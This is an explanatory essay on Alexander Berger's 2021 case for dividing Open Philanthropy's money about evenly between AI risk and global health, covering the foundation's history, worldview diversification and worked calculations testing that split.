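# Alexander Berger's 2021 case for splitting Open Philanthropy's money between AI risk and global health, and what the funder did next

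## Open Philanthropy and the 2021 interview

Open Philanthropy was an American foundation that gave away mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation grew up within effective altruism, a community whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Members have long disagreed about what does the most good. Some want to help people and animals alive today, because donors can see whether the help works, while others want to protect the very long-term future, because far more people may live then than now.

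Open Philanthropy funded work on both AI risk and global health. In July 2021 Alexander Berger, one of its two chief executives, defended that choice in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a long podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work. He thought the foundation would be more successful and more attractive to outsiders as a half-and-half organisation than if it worked only on AI risk.

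### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a side project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence of results at a low cost. GiveWell's recommendations include the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Tuna and Moskovitz met the GiveWell staff in 2011, while they were setting up their own foundation, Good Ventures. Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) that the two donors aimed to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes and would consider any cause. Tuna joined GiveWell's board, spent a year talking to other philanthropists and advisers, and concluded that GiveWell's values were the closest to her own. The two organisations then agreed to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, but they did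 not merge, and neither gained authority over the other's money.

Their joint project, GiveWell Labs, had a much wider brief than GiveWell. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, its staff asked what someone with millions or even billions of dollars should fund to have the greatest impact, and they would consider any cause in any country. They came to judge a cause by its importance, how far other funders neglected it, and its tractability, meaning the chance that money would make a difference. By 2013 they were looking into scientific research and global catastrophic risks. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and GiveWell (2017) dates its independence to June 2017. It shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019, by which time it had directed nearly $1 billion in grants. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that more than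 $200 million of that went out in 2019.

### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI

Karnofsky did more than anyone to bring AI risk into the foundation, though he started out as a critic. He described his change of mind in a personal document from 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 some acquaintances introduced him to the "value alignment problem", the worry that a very powerful AI might pursue goals that conflict with human values. They pointed him to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and to the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky found the idea fascinating and could follow its basic logic, but he held back because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He reasoned that a problem that important ought to have experts, and that their silence probably meant they had strong objections they were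 not bothering to state. Some MIRI supporters he met argued that, given the stakes, even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity, but he rejected that reasoning.

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing objection. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be agents, systems that act on the world to reach a goal. He thought engineers might instead build tools, systems that work out an answer for people to act on. He published the criticism at length.

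Over the next three years Karnofsky gave up his inference from the experts' silence. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked on machine learning, and gathered that their colleagues had no concrete grounds for dismissing the risks and were mostly uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which set out arguments close to MIRI's. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it drew a good deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and Karnofsky saw no critic in the field use his own distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that no academic field had real expertise in the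 subject, so nobody had been holding back a decisive rebuttal.

Most of this removed a reason for doubt without showing that the danger is large. Two of his other updates were more directly about the danger. Progress in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also came to expect transformative AI sooner. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

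The foundation began funding the field in small steps. In 2015 it helped pay for a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, and commissioned a survey of the field. The following year Karnofsky made the cause a major priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but with only moderate confidence, and was firm only that it was at least 1%. The "bet", as he called it, was mainly of senior staff time, which the foundation had less of to spare than money. He thought that well-meant work in this area could easily do harm. For instance, publicity about AI risk might encourage crude press coverage, which could lead to premature regulation.

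Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give heavy weight to the judgement of individual leaders, so one person's change of mind could change what it funded. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his own shift from sceptic to advocate a major factor in the decision to fund AI work. He also reported a related change. He used to be pessimistic about any project without good feedback loops, meaning the chance to try something, see how it goes and adjust. He became less so after reading the history of philanthropy, where he kept finding people who seemed to have achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning ahead. He still thought that much of the effective altruism community underrated feedback, and Berger gave it more weight in the 2021 interview than Karnofsky had.

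### Worldviews and the division of the money

Open Philanthropy had taken up both bed nets and AI risk, and it needed a way to choose between them. That choice depends on large questions on which thoughtful people disagree. Longtermism is one answer to those questions. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, defined it for 80,000 Hours as the idea that, to find the actions with the largest impact, we should think mostly about their effects quite far in the future, potentially hundreds of thousands of years away. On this view, so many people may live in that time that the effects on them will usually determine which action is best.

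Open Philanthropy called a package of beliefs like this a "worldview". Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines the term as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morals or the right way to reason under uncertainty, and often all of these at once. For example, campaigns against battery cages look extraordinarily cost-effective to someone who thinks a chicken matters even a few per cent as much as a human, but a waste of money to someone who gives chickens no moral weight. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible, rather than only its best guess. Karnofsky added that the phrase did not imply any particular split, least of all an even one.

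Open Philanthropy gave tentative proportions in a January 2018 update, which described three worldviews that it took seriously. One was long-termist, and the other two focused on the nearer term but differed over whether animals count. Open Philanthropy planned to divide the capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for a good grant. The long-termist buckets would probably receive at least half of the capital, and about a tenth would go to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. Staff could only advise on the split, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

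Open Philanthropy had raised the idea of giving half or more of its money to long-term work in writing three years before Berger's interview, but it was slower to spend the money. In April 2019, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* quoted the previous year's plan, which said "we tentatively expect to recommend large allocations" to long-term work, although it was less "shovel-ready" than work with nearer results. The foundation had decided for the moment to hold more money in reserve and keep its existing budgets roughly level.

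The yearly grants therefore leaned the opposite way from the plan. Berger put the foundation's total giving in 2021 at "a couple hundred million dollars a year", and 80,000 Hours' description of the episode put the part he oversaw at around $175 million. Both figures are rough, but together they imply that the longtermist programmes got the smaller share of each year's grants.

### Two chief executives

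Karnofsky announced Berger's promotion to co-CEO in June 2021, a month before the interview. The new titles mostly recognised how the two men already worked. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* that each now reported directly to the board. Karnofsky kept the grants on AI risk and on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, along with efforts to get more people working to safeguard the long-run future, including the effective altruism community. Berger took global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes, and led the search for new ones.

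Longtermist staff judged a grant by roughly how far it raised the probability of a very long-lasting, good future, while Berger's staff judged it by how much health or wellbeing it added, counting health in units such as years of life. Karnofsky expected Berger's programmes to show recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some premises behind the longtermist work might not become clear for decades.

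Berger's side funded risky projects as well as proven remedies. He told 80,000 Hours that about half of its giving to date had gone to GiveWell's top charities. Much of the rest went to long shots. He mentioned $17.5 million for Target Malaria, a consortium trying to develop a gene drive, a genetic change that could crash the population of the mosquito species responsible for most malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. His team was also recruiting people to make grants on air pollution in South Asia and on advocacy for better foreign aid.

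Until that summer the foundation had called this side of its work "near-termism", and before that "short-termism", which Berger described as "even more of a slur". Staff brainstormed alternatives and surveyed people inside and outside the organisation. "Evident impact" came about third. They settled on "global health and wellbeing" because it describes what the grants are meant to increase. Karnofsky wrote that the old label gave the false impression that the work placed no value on future generations. Berger similarly objected that it suggested helping people sooner is better in itself or that future people count for less, neither of which he believed. He said his differences with the longtermists had more to do with how to reason under uncertainty than with values.

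### Berger and the episode

Berger came to this work through GiveWell. As a student at Stanford he read Peter Singer, the philosopher who argues that people in rich countries have demanding duties to the global poor, and felt "beaten over the head with a stick". He took time off to live in India, where he passed children begging every day on his way to the school where he worked. He worried that giving them money would reward them for staying out of class, so he decided to give to the best charity he could find instead. He searched Google for "best charity" and found GiveWell. He volunteered there for a summer, and his work included adding page numbers to the website's citations. He joined the staff in July 2011 as its fifth employee, according to the EA Forum's short biography, *Alexander Berger*.

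At GiveWell, Berger reviewed evidence and estimated cost-effectiveness for possible top charities. That same year he gave a kidney to a stranger and argued in *The New York Times* for a system of paying kidney donors. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) counts him as a co-founder of the foundation, where he first led policy grants. By 2021 he had little to do with individual grants, even on his own side. Programme officers made most of those decisions, and he had devoted much of the previous two years to the team that picks new causes.

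The episode came out on 12 July 2021. Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, told listeners that the podcast had covered longtermism directly several times but had never given an episode to the rival school. He and his producer had asked around for the best person to represent it, and people named Berger. The plan was for Berger to make the case for global health and wellbeing and then say which arguments for longtermism he found most persuasive. Berger said he had wanted to come on partly because his team was hiring.

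Wiblin also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had for a few years been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, though the grants did not come from Berger's side. Karnofsky had listed the organisation in 2018 among the main recipients of the effective altruism budget, which by 2021 belonged to the longtermist half. Berger was arguing for his programmes on a show that his colleague's programmes supported, before a host who said that a large fraction of the expected value of his career depended on AI. Wiblin pressed him from the longtermist side at several points. The financial tie matters more to whether an outsider would have divided the money in anything like this way, a question neither man had much reason to raise.

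Berger spoke about the AI grants as joint head of the foundation and an advocate for its global health work, but he did not run them. He called his view of longtermism "more personal than professional". He guessed that his scientists might have spent more on preparing for pandemics like COVID-19 than Karnofsky's biosecurity team had, but said he could be wrong because he had not looked up the figures.

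## Berger's case for funding AI risk without going all in

Berger told 80,000 Hours that he was very sympathetic to the longtermist idea that most moral value lies in the far future. He had "shockingly little sympathy" for the view that humanity has no real chance of lasting millions of years, since other mammal species have done so and humans are far more widespread than most of them. But he doubted that thoughts about the far future should guide what we do now. He thought people may have little power to predict or steer events that far off, and he saw a high chance that anyone who thinks otherwise is somehow confused.

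Berger's own history fits his claim that the disagreement was more about reasoning than about values. In a later interview, The Browser's *Alexander Berger On Philanthrophic Opportunities And Normal Awesome Altruism*, he recalled that he used to lean towards a "person-affecting" view of ethics, which gives little or no weight to the good of creating new people. He had resisted the idea that having a child is comparable to saving a life, partly because it would make every parent a moral hero. While deciding whether to have children, he thought about how much his parents had given him for so little selfish return, and he no longer found the objection convincing. He came to believe that creating a life and saving one bring similar benefits. Many people reach longtermism from that position, so his reluctance to commit fully to it needs another explanation.

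### Cluster thinking and the caged chickens

Berger's explanation was "cluster thinking", which he called the crux. The term comes from Karnofsky's 2014 GiveWell blog post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. A sequence thinker builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each part and accepts the result. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several angles and weighs each conclusion by how reliable that angle seems, so an argument built on guesswork has limited influence, however large its estimate. Karnofsky would give a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

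His worked example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then discounts the estimates. He halves the vaccine estimate for optimistic evidence and halves it again for doubts about the organisation, leaving a quarter. He cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is so speculative, then successively cuts what remains by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poorer record of similar charities. Only one part in 8,000 is left, but the space charity still wins if the original estimate of future lives was big enough. The cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses vaccines because most of the reliable evidence favours them.

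Berger had a similar complaint about longtermists who mention the 10^40 stars that humanity might settle. A number like that outweighs everything else in the calculation, even though "all that happened is somebody said something." He was still willing to maximise expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But he wanted rules of thumb and past experience to limit how much any one estimate could influence his decisions.

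Like Karnofsky, he used caged chickens as his example, here to show what happens without such a limit. A funder unsure whether a chicken's day in a cage counts as much as a human's or not at all might weight each view by its probability. Suppose, using figures that are not Berger's, that a dollar can spare either 100 chicken-days of suffering or one human-day. If the funder thinks there is a 2% chance that chickens count equally, a dollar spent on chickens has twice the expected value of one spent on humans, so chickens should get all the money. If the chance is 0.5%, it has half the expected value, and chickens should get none. A small change in the estimated probability can therefore move the whole budget, as long as further dollars achieve as much as the first.

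Worldview diversification avoids this by giving each view a share of the money. Berger admitted he had no rigorous defence of it, but he did not consider that a devastating objection, because "I just trust philosophy a little bit less." He also wanted to keep the number of worldviews small, because a foundation that diversified at every disagreement would end up with the same mix of causes the world already funds.

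Economic growth was a test case. Early estimates by Berger's team suggested that advocacy for growth could compete with GiveWell's top charities on a common scale, so it didn't need its own share of the portfolio. If the estimates had shown it to be a million times better than saving a life, he might have discussed giving it perhaps 20%, a figure he called "totally made up". He trusted the calculation when the result looked reasonable and turned to diversification when it did not. This approach depends heavily on the funder's sense of what is reasonable, and Berger conceded that the results could be "pretty post-hoc".

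### Cluelessness

Berger said he had only recently begun to grapple with cluelessness. He gave an example from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which someone who saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago may have sped up history by a tiny fraction of a year, so that perhaps a hundred more people are alive today. The rescuer could not have foreseen this effect, which is much larger than the one life saved.

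Cluelessness about long-run effects is as much a problem for bed nets as for AI grants. Berger kept relying on the everyday intuition that saving lives is good, while admitting that he could not show it to be philosophically true. Wiblin objected that this does not solve the problem, because a clueless person also has no good reason to think that the distant effects of saving a life are positive. Berger agreed, and said that at some point "you've got to leave the house." Cluelessness therefore gave him a reason to be modest and to hedge, but no reason to favour global health over AI.

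### AI work and the problem of feedback

Berger was "really very glad" that Open Philanthropy worked on AI risk, though he warned that the subject was not his area and that he might be badly confused about it. He thought it very plausible that a huge change would come this century and affect the whole future, but he found it hard to know what a funder could do to make that change go better. He felt a disconnect between the enormous stakes and the actual work, such as trying to "train a language model to reliably not swear". He said the two might well be deeply connected, but it was hard to look at such a project and feel that it was the most important thing in the world.

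He was more critical of what Wiblin called "broad longtermism", which tries to help the distant future by improving things like society's judgement or relations between countries. Berger accepted the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that training makes people better forecasters, but could not see how a CIA analyst who was better at predicting a foreign leader's death would prevent an AI catastrophe. Better predictions might even make war more likely. If China knew for certain how the United States would respond to an invasion of Taiwan, it might be more willing to invade.

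He thought projects like these lacked both the measurable results of global health and the direct bearing on humanity's survival that AI work might have. He repeated to The Browser that he often preferred the two ends of the spectrum to the middle. When asked what he would change if he had Karnofsky's job, he said he would change very little, but would lean slightly towards grants that make sense from several worldviews.

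Berger's main practical worry about AI work was that it lacked the feedback available in other causes. Funding for campaigns to get hens out of cages grew more than tenfold because people could see that the early campaigns had worked. If the American prison population had risen after five years of grants for criminal justice reform, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to question them. Randomised trials could show that a new generation of bed nets was 20% more effective than the last. Each gain of this kind is modest, but they compound, and Berger suspected that people underestimate how much is lost without them.

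Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer at the time, said in his talk *Potential risks from advanced AI* that it was really hard to tell whether the work on AI risk was helping. He proposed tracking the growth of the field, which the team could at least measure, though he was not sure that growth was the right aim.

Wiblin replied that some safety researchers get quick feedback, because people who try to make existing systems follow instructions soon find out whether their fixes work. Berger called that work "awesome" and said that his colleague Ajeya Cotra hoped to fund more of it. But he distinguished progress on a project from progress on reducing the risk, using an example from biosecurity. A funder can check whether laboratories are using a new method of genetic sequencing, but nobody can observe how much it has lowered the chance of human extinction. Similarly, if a model stops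 swearing, researchers can tell that the training worked on that model, but they don't yet know whether the method would control a far more capable system.

Berger told Wiblin that if humanity has only one chance to get AI right, "we're pretty doomed". Wiblin suggested that a funder who was unsure might give up on that scenario and concentrate on the one where people can fix problems as they appear. That makes sense if the one-chance scenario is hopeless, but someone who thinks it likely and still winnable has a reason to fund the work with the poorest feedback.

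### Grants that might do harm

Berger thought longtermists had paid too little attention to sign uncertainty, the possibility that their work makes things worse. His friend Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, had suggested on Twitter that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI risk was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and so speed up AI progress. Berger said he had not seen the community grapple with this idea, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad.

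Some later evidence supports part of Nielsen's suspicion. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how people motivated by safety helped advance AI there and at other companies. They developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed for bigger language models partly because he thought safety research needed them. Both efforts contributed to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the field.

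According to the essay, this kind of training was probably important in making ChatGPT pleasant to use. If so, teaching a language model to behave well mattered a great deal, though partly because it made AI a more attractive product. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has argued that the training made little difference to ChatGPT's success, and the essay leaves open whether faster AI progress was bad for the world.

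Berger gave two more examples of how a warning can backfire. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who start thinking about humanity's vast future wants to end it, and that ending it is 1,000 times easier than protecting it. That person would then undo the work of all the rest. The second example came from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who supported detecting asteroids but opposed building the technology to deflect them. He thought dangerous impacts were so rare that someone would be more likely to use the technology as a threat than to save the Earth. Berger said his longtermist colleagues thought about such risks a lot, which was partly why they did not give money to everyone who shared their values.

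Wiblin thought the position less hopeless. He was perhaps 55% or 60% confident that certain changes, such as less global warming, would make the long-run future better, and he thought even a small edge could matter a lot because the future is so large. Berger doubted that anyone could get much beyond 50%. A real project depends on many such judgements, and the edge shrinks quickly as they combine. If a project works through two independent steps, each with a 55% chance of pushing in the intended direction, and two errors cancel out, the chance that the project helps is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%.

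He also pointed out that the money has other uses. Longtermists, he said, "actually need to win" the claim that fighting climate change affects the far future differently from saving the life of a child in rural West Africa. He was too uncertain to bet everything on saving the child being worse for the future, though he did not claim it was better.

Wiblin then suggested that there might be a 50% chance that the world is too chaotic to influence, and a 50% chance that people who try to improve it usually succeed a little. Trying loses nothing in the first case, he argued, so it makes sense to act as though the second were true. He noted that this argument fails if a third case, in which trying tends to do harm, is equally likely. Berger thought the assumption that trying helps was reasonable in ordinary life but "extremely bad" for dangers that humans create. Even so, he favoured concentrated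 bets on AI and biological risks, and thought it crazy how little society invested in them.

### Where more money could go

Berger's most concrete argument was that the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money". Global health already had large institutions and billions of dollars from other funders, so a new donor could expand established programmes.

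Global health giving had limits too. Berger estimated that a dollar does roughly 100 times as much good for the world's poorest people as it does in rich countries, and that charities like the Against Malaria Foundation do about ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. That left little room for anything to beat them on a large scale. He illustrated this with figures from memory. The world loses about 2.5 billion years of healthy life to death and illness every year. If GiveWell's charities can save one of those years for $50, then $1 billion saves 20 million, or 0.8% of the total. To be equally cost-effective, a budget 100 times larger would have to remove 80% of the world's burden of disease. Berger guessed that returns would fall steeply well before the budget had grown even tenfold.

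Air pollution in India shows how high the bar was. Berger said it accounted for almost 3% of healthy years lost worldwide, about 75 million on his figures, while philanthropists spent only about $7 million a year on the problem. Quadrupling that spending would add $21 million. If the extra money cut pollution by 1%, and the harm fell in proportion, it would save about 750,000 healthy years at $28 each. That beats the $50 bar by less than a factor of two, and Berger thought even a 1% cut would be hard to achieve.

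Timing was also a reason to spend on health first. As the world gets healthier, the cheapest ways to save lives run out. Berger told The Browser that saving a child's life cost around $5,000, several times more than during the vaccine campaigns of the 1990s. He expected the longtermists to learn much more about the future of technology over the next decade or two. That is a good reason to save money for later AI grants if there is time to use what the staff learn, but a weaker one for a donor who expects transformative AI within those two decades. Karnofsky had already given that possibility at least a 10% chance in 2016.

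Berger thought the case for longtermism was in many ways stronger for a person choosing a career than for a foundation, because the field was small and drew many of its people from effective altruism. But he advised committed longtermists to build broadly useful skills, because he expected the field's best recommendations to change.

### The benefits of a mixed foundation

Berger also thought global health work could help the longtermist side. By 2021 Open Philanthropy knew much more about policy advocacy in the United States than it had five years earlier, mostly from work outside longtermism. The longtermists were drawing on that experience and sometimes hiring the same firms. Contacts from that work were useful too. The foundation had funded Waitlist Zero, which campaigned for compensation for living kidney donors. During the pandemic, Waitlist Zero's founder used some of Open Philanthropy's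 money to start 1Day Sooner, which promoted vaccine trials that deliberately expose volunteers to COVID-19. Berger doubted that the founder could have done so without the earlier grants. He also expected a mixed foundation to find it easier to recruit staff and, eventually, to raise money.

Wiblin doubted that people who make AI grants learn much from animal welfare work, and thought they could study other philanthropists' successes more cheaply. Berger agreed that history was useful, but said people often learn more from their own mistakes and their colleagues'. Wiblin was also uneasy about funding one programme because it makes another look good. Berger said that would be a problem if the staff privately thought the money was wasted, but he believed in the health work for its own sake.

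Because of these benefits, he guessed that even a funder who cared only about the long-run future might put 10% or 20% of its portfolio into global health and wellbeing. He expected returns in longtermism to diminish steeply, so the last dollar might achieve far less than the average one, possibly orders of magnitude less. Longtermists might then gladly give up the last tenth of their money for lessons that improved how they spent the rest. He said this would not justify an even split. The other 30 or 40 percentage points of such a split rest on his reluctance to bet everything on one worldview.

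### About half and half

When Wiblin asked for a figure, Berger said that a split of about 50% for longtermism and 50% for global health and wellbeing made sense and was probably where the foundation would end up, though either share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Berger was describing an expected long-run split between two portfolios. In 2021 both sides were still spending well below their planned allocations, and the longtermist side had further to grow. The longtermist half had to cover biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community as well as AI, and Berger did not say how much of it AI should get.

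Berger thought several things could shift the balance. If one side could not find enough good grants, that would be a strong argument for giving more to the other, and he expected global health to find large opportunities more easily. Longtermists might deserve more if they could spend on a large scale with a better and more robust chance of success. They might also deserve somewhat more if they had a wider range of causes. With ten unrelated projects, some of them measurable, longtermism would no longer be a single concentrated bet, and he would feel less need to hedge against it. He called this a "tweak around the edges" and was not sure that Karnofsky agreed.

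Berger did not derive the 50% from a formula. He wished the foundation had better principles for setting the split, but said, "I really don't think we do at this point."

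## Does the argument for splitting the money hold?

Berger had no rigorous defence of splitting the money, but Karnofsky had tried to give one in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He attached rough numbers to the policy, so we can check how much of a split those numbers support. He began with the case against splitting.

### Backing the best guess

Karnofsky compared bed nets with corporate campaigns against battery cages. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should then think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. Someone who values a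 human's year 100 times as much as a hen's should still think they do 100 times as much good, and someone who gives hens no weight should think they do none. The two causes do about equal good per dollar only if the right weight for hens falls in a narrow range.

One worldview is therefore probably much better than the others, and a funder could back its best guess. If that guess looks 10,000 times better than the alternatives, even a 1% chance of being right is enough to justify backing it. Investors spread their money because losing it all would ruin them, but a foundation does not go bankrupt when its grants achieve nothing. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to be "risk neutral", meaning it should care only about the average good it could expect to do. That rules out the easiest defence of a split, that some of the money is bound to do some good.

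### Diminishing returns

Karnofsky's main answer was that each cause runs out of good uses for money. For AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities. Beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

Karnofsky then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one. He calculated that splitting the budget evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting everything into the best worldview only doubles its 5 units to 10.

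On these numbers, though, the funder would do better than an even spread by giving about 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, which yields nearly 16 units. The result also depends on having ten worldviews to choose from, whereas Berger was dividing money between two portfolios.

Karnofsky's curve can be extended to two portfolios as an illustration, though he did not work out that case himself. If ten times the money does twice the good, the good grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the money. If the same sum does *r* times as much good in AI as in global health, the best ratio of the AI budget to the health budget is *r* to the power 1.43.

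| AI's advantage at equal spending | Best split, AI/health | Good lost by an even split | Good lost by giving AI everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50/50 | 0% | 38% |
| 2 times | 73/27 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 times | 91/9 | 9% | 6% |
| 100 times | 99.9/0.1 | 18% | 0.1% |

On this curve, going all in beats an even split if one side is five times as good as the other. The two strategies do equally well when the better side is about 4.3 times as good. Berger's range of 30% to 70% for each side is right only if neither side is more than about 1.8 times as good as the other, which is a very precise claim about causes that nobody knows how to compare.

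The curve also partly supports Berger's case. Halving a budget loses only 19% of the good it does, so an even split can never lose more than that. Putting all the money into the wrong side loses 81% if the other side is five times as good. A funder with no idea which side is better therefore has a good reason to split the money, even if it is risk neutral.

The shape of the curve is a guess, and it may differ between AI and global health. Karnofsky saw little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to the global poor. Suppose that ten times the money in global health does five times the good, while AI keeps the original curve. If the whole budget would do as much good in AI as in global health, AI should get only about 26% of it. For AI to get half, the whole budget would have to do nearly 1.8 times as much good there as in global health.

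If every extra dollar spent on health did as much good as the last, AI should get money only until its next dollar did no more good than a dollar spent on health. The rest would go to health, however large the total became. Berger expected the returns to GiveWell's kind of charity to fall steeply too, so his view lies somewhere between these cases.

### The same ballpark

Diminishing returns can't justify splitting the money if one worldview is vastly better than the rest. Karnofsky accepted this, but thought the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark" of expected value. He doubted the whole method people use to estimate such values, and he saw that intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it. Some longtermists told him that the far future would be the best focus even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be misguided. He thought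 this left them no realistic way to change their minds.

A longtermist can reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Being 99% sure that the case for longtermism is wrong only divides its enormous estimate by 100. Karnofsky's doubt has to be a reason not to count the size of the future in the usual way, rather than just a reason to lower the probability, and he admitted that he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model.

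He gave a second calculation to show how hidden mistakes favour spreading the money. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money evenly now yields at least 1,008 units, while putting it all into the favourite yields 208 on average. But this result depends on assuming that each worldview is equally likely to be the one worth 1,000 units. That assumption makes the favourite worth about 104 units in expectation at equal spending and each of the others about 101, so the calculation starts with worldviews of nearly equal expected value. A longtermist would say that the worldview worth 1,000 units is far more likely to be the one focused on the long-term future.

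Karnofsky's own views made the assumption harder to defend. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 update, he gave at least a 10% chance that he would come to think preventing extinction is worth a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today implies. That figure leaves out how much a grant changes the odds of preventing extinction. Still, for AI and health to end up within a factor of two of each other, the small effect of a grant would have to offset the factor of a trillion almost exactly. He also conceded that judging every grant on one scale would probably send nearly all the money to a single worldview.

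### Values without a common scale

The foundation therefore came to rely more on the idea that some worldviews have no common scale. The 2018 update illustrated this with chickens. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to the view that a chicken counts for 1% of a human, and a 90% chance to the view that it counts for nothing. With one human as the unit, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a human on average, which is enough to favour the hen campaigns. But if the funder uses one chicken as the unit, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The second view then dominates the average and the money goes to people, yet neither view gives the funder a reason to choose one unit over the other.

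Karnofsky thought a similar problem arose when people weighed creating happy future lives against helping people already alive. A separate problem is that some people reject longtermism because they distrust calculations built on speculation, and a funder can't fairly settle that disagreement with another such calculation.

The 2016 essay offered a way to divide money without a common scale. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich, and so are behind a "veil of ignorance", might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will put some into each person's favourite cause. Suppose ten people have equal chances of getting the whole fortune, and Karnofsky's curve holds. Without an agreement, each has a one in ten chance of 2 units of good, by their own standard, and otherwise gets nothing, which averages 0.2. If the winner must share equally, each is sure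 of 1 unit. The longtermist gains proportionally as much as anyone else, however large the future stakes are.

This argument avoids the ballpark assumption, but it still depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would expect 1 unit with or without the agreement. Also, nobody actually made the agreement. Tuna and Moskovitz already know they have the money, and other rich donors have not promised to fund AI safety in return. Karnofsky presented the idea as a good rule of thumb for a funder that can't compare the options directly.

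Philosophers have since tried to make the bargaining idea exact. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes an approach in which imaginary agents represent the moral theories a person finds plausible. Each agent gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's confidence in its theory, and the agents then bargain. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives the example of a donor who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. A natural proposal is that she give 60% of her donations to global health. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

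On this approach, Berger's range means that he was between 30% and 70% confident in each side, which is much easier to defend than a claim that the two are almost equally cost-effective. But the approach ignores how much more good one side's grants would do if that side were right, and Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do that. In its 2018 update, the foundation considered a worldview with a 20% chance of being right, whose best grants would be 1,000 times as good as its rival's if it was. It thought such a worldview should get more than 20% of the money, though less than a straightforward calculation would give it.

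The update also allowed for conditional deals. For instance, the agents might agree to move money towards long-term work if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be above some level. They might also take account of other donors. If nearly all the world's philanthropy followed one of two equally appealing worldviews, a new funder would have a reason to favour the neglected one. In 2021 this was a reason to favour AI, because other donors already gave billions of dollars to global health.

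Karnofsky's practical arguments support a smaller hedge. He wanted the foundation to have "option value", the ability to expand quickly in a cause if its views change, which requires staff who already know the field. But he thought most of this benefit came from one full-time specialist with part-time support from one to three colleagues. Keeping global health open as an option this way would cost far less than half of a multibillion-dollar fortune.

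### Fixed budgets and missed trades

A funder that accepts a split can still divide the money badly from year to year. Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, objected to giving each cause a fixed sum every year in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). He argued that this makes the funder value the same results differently at different times.

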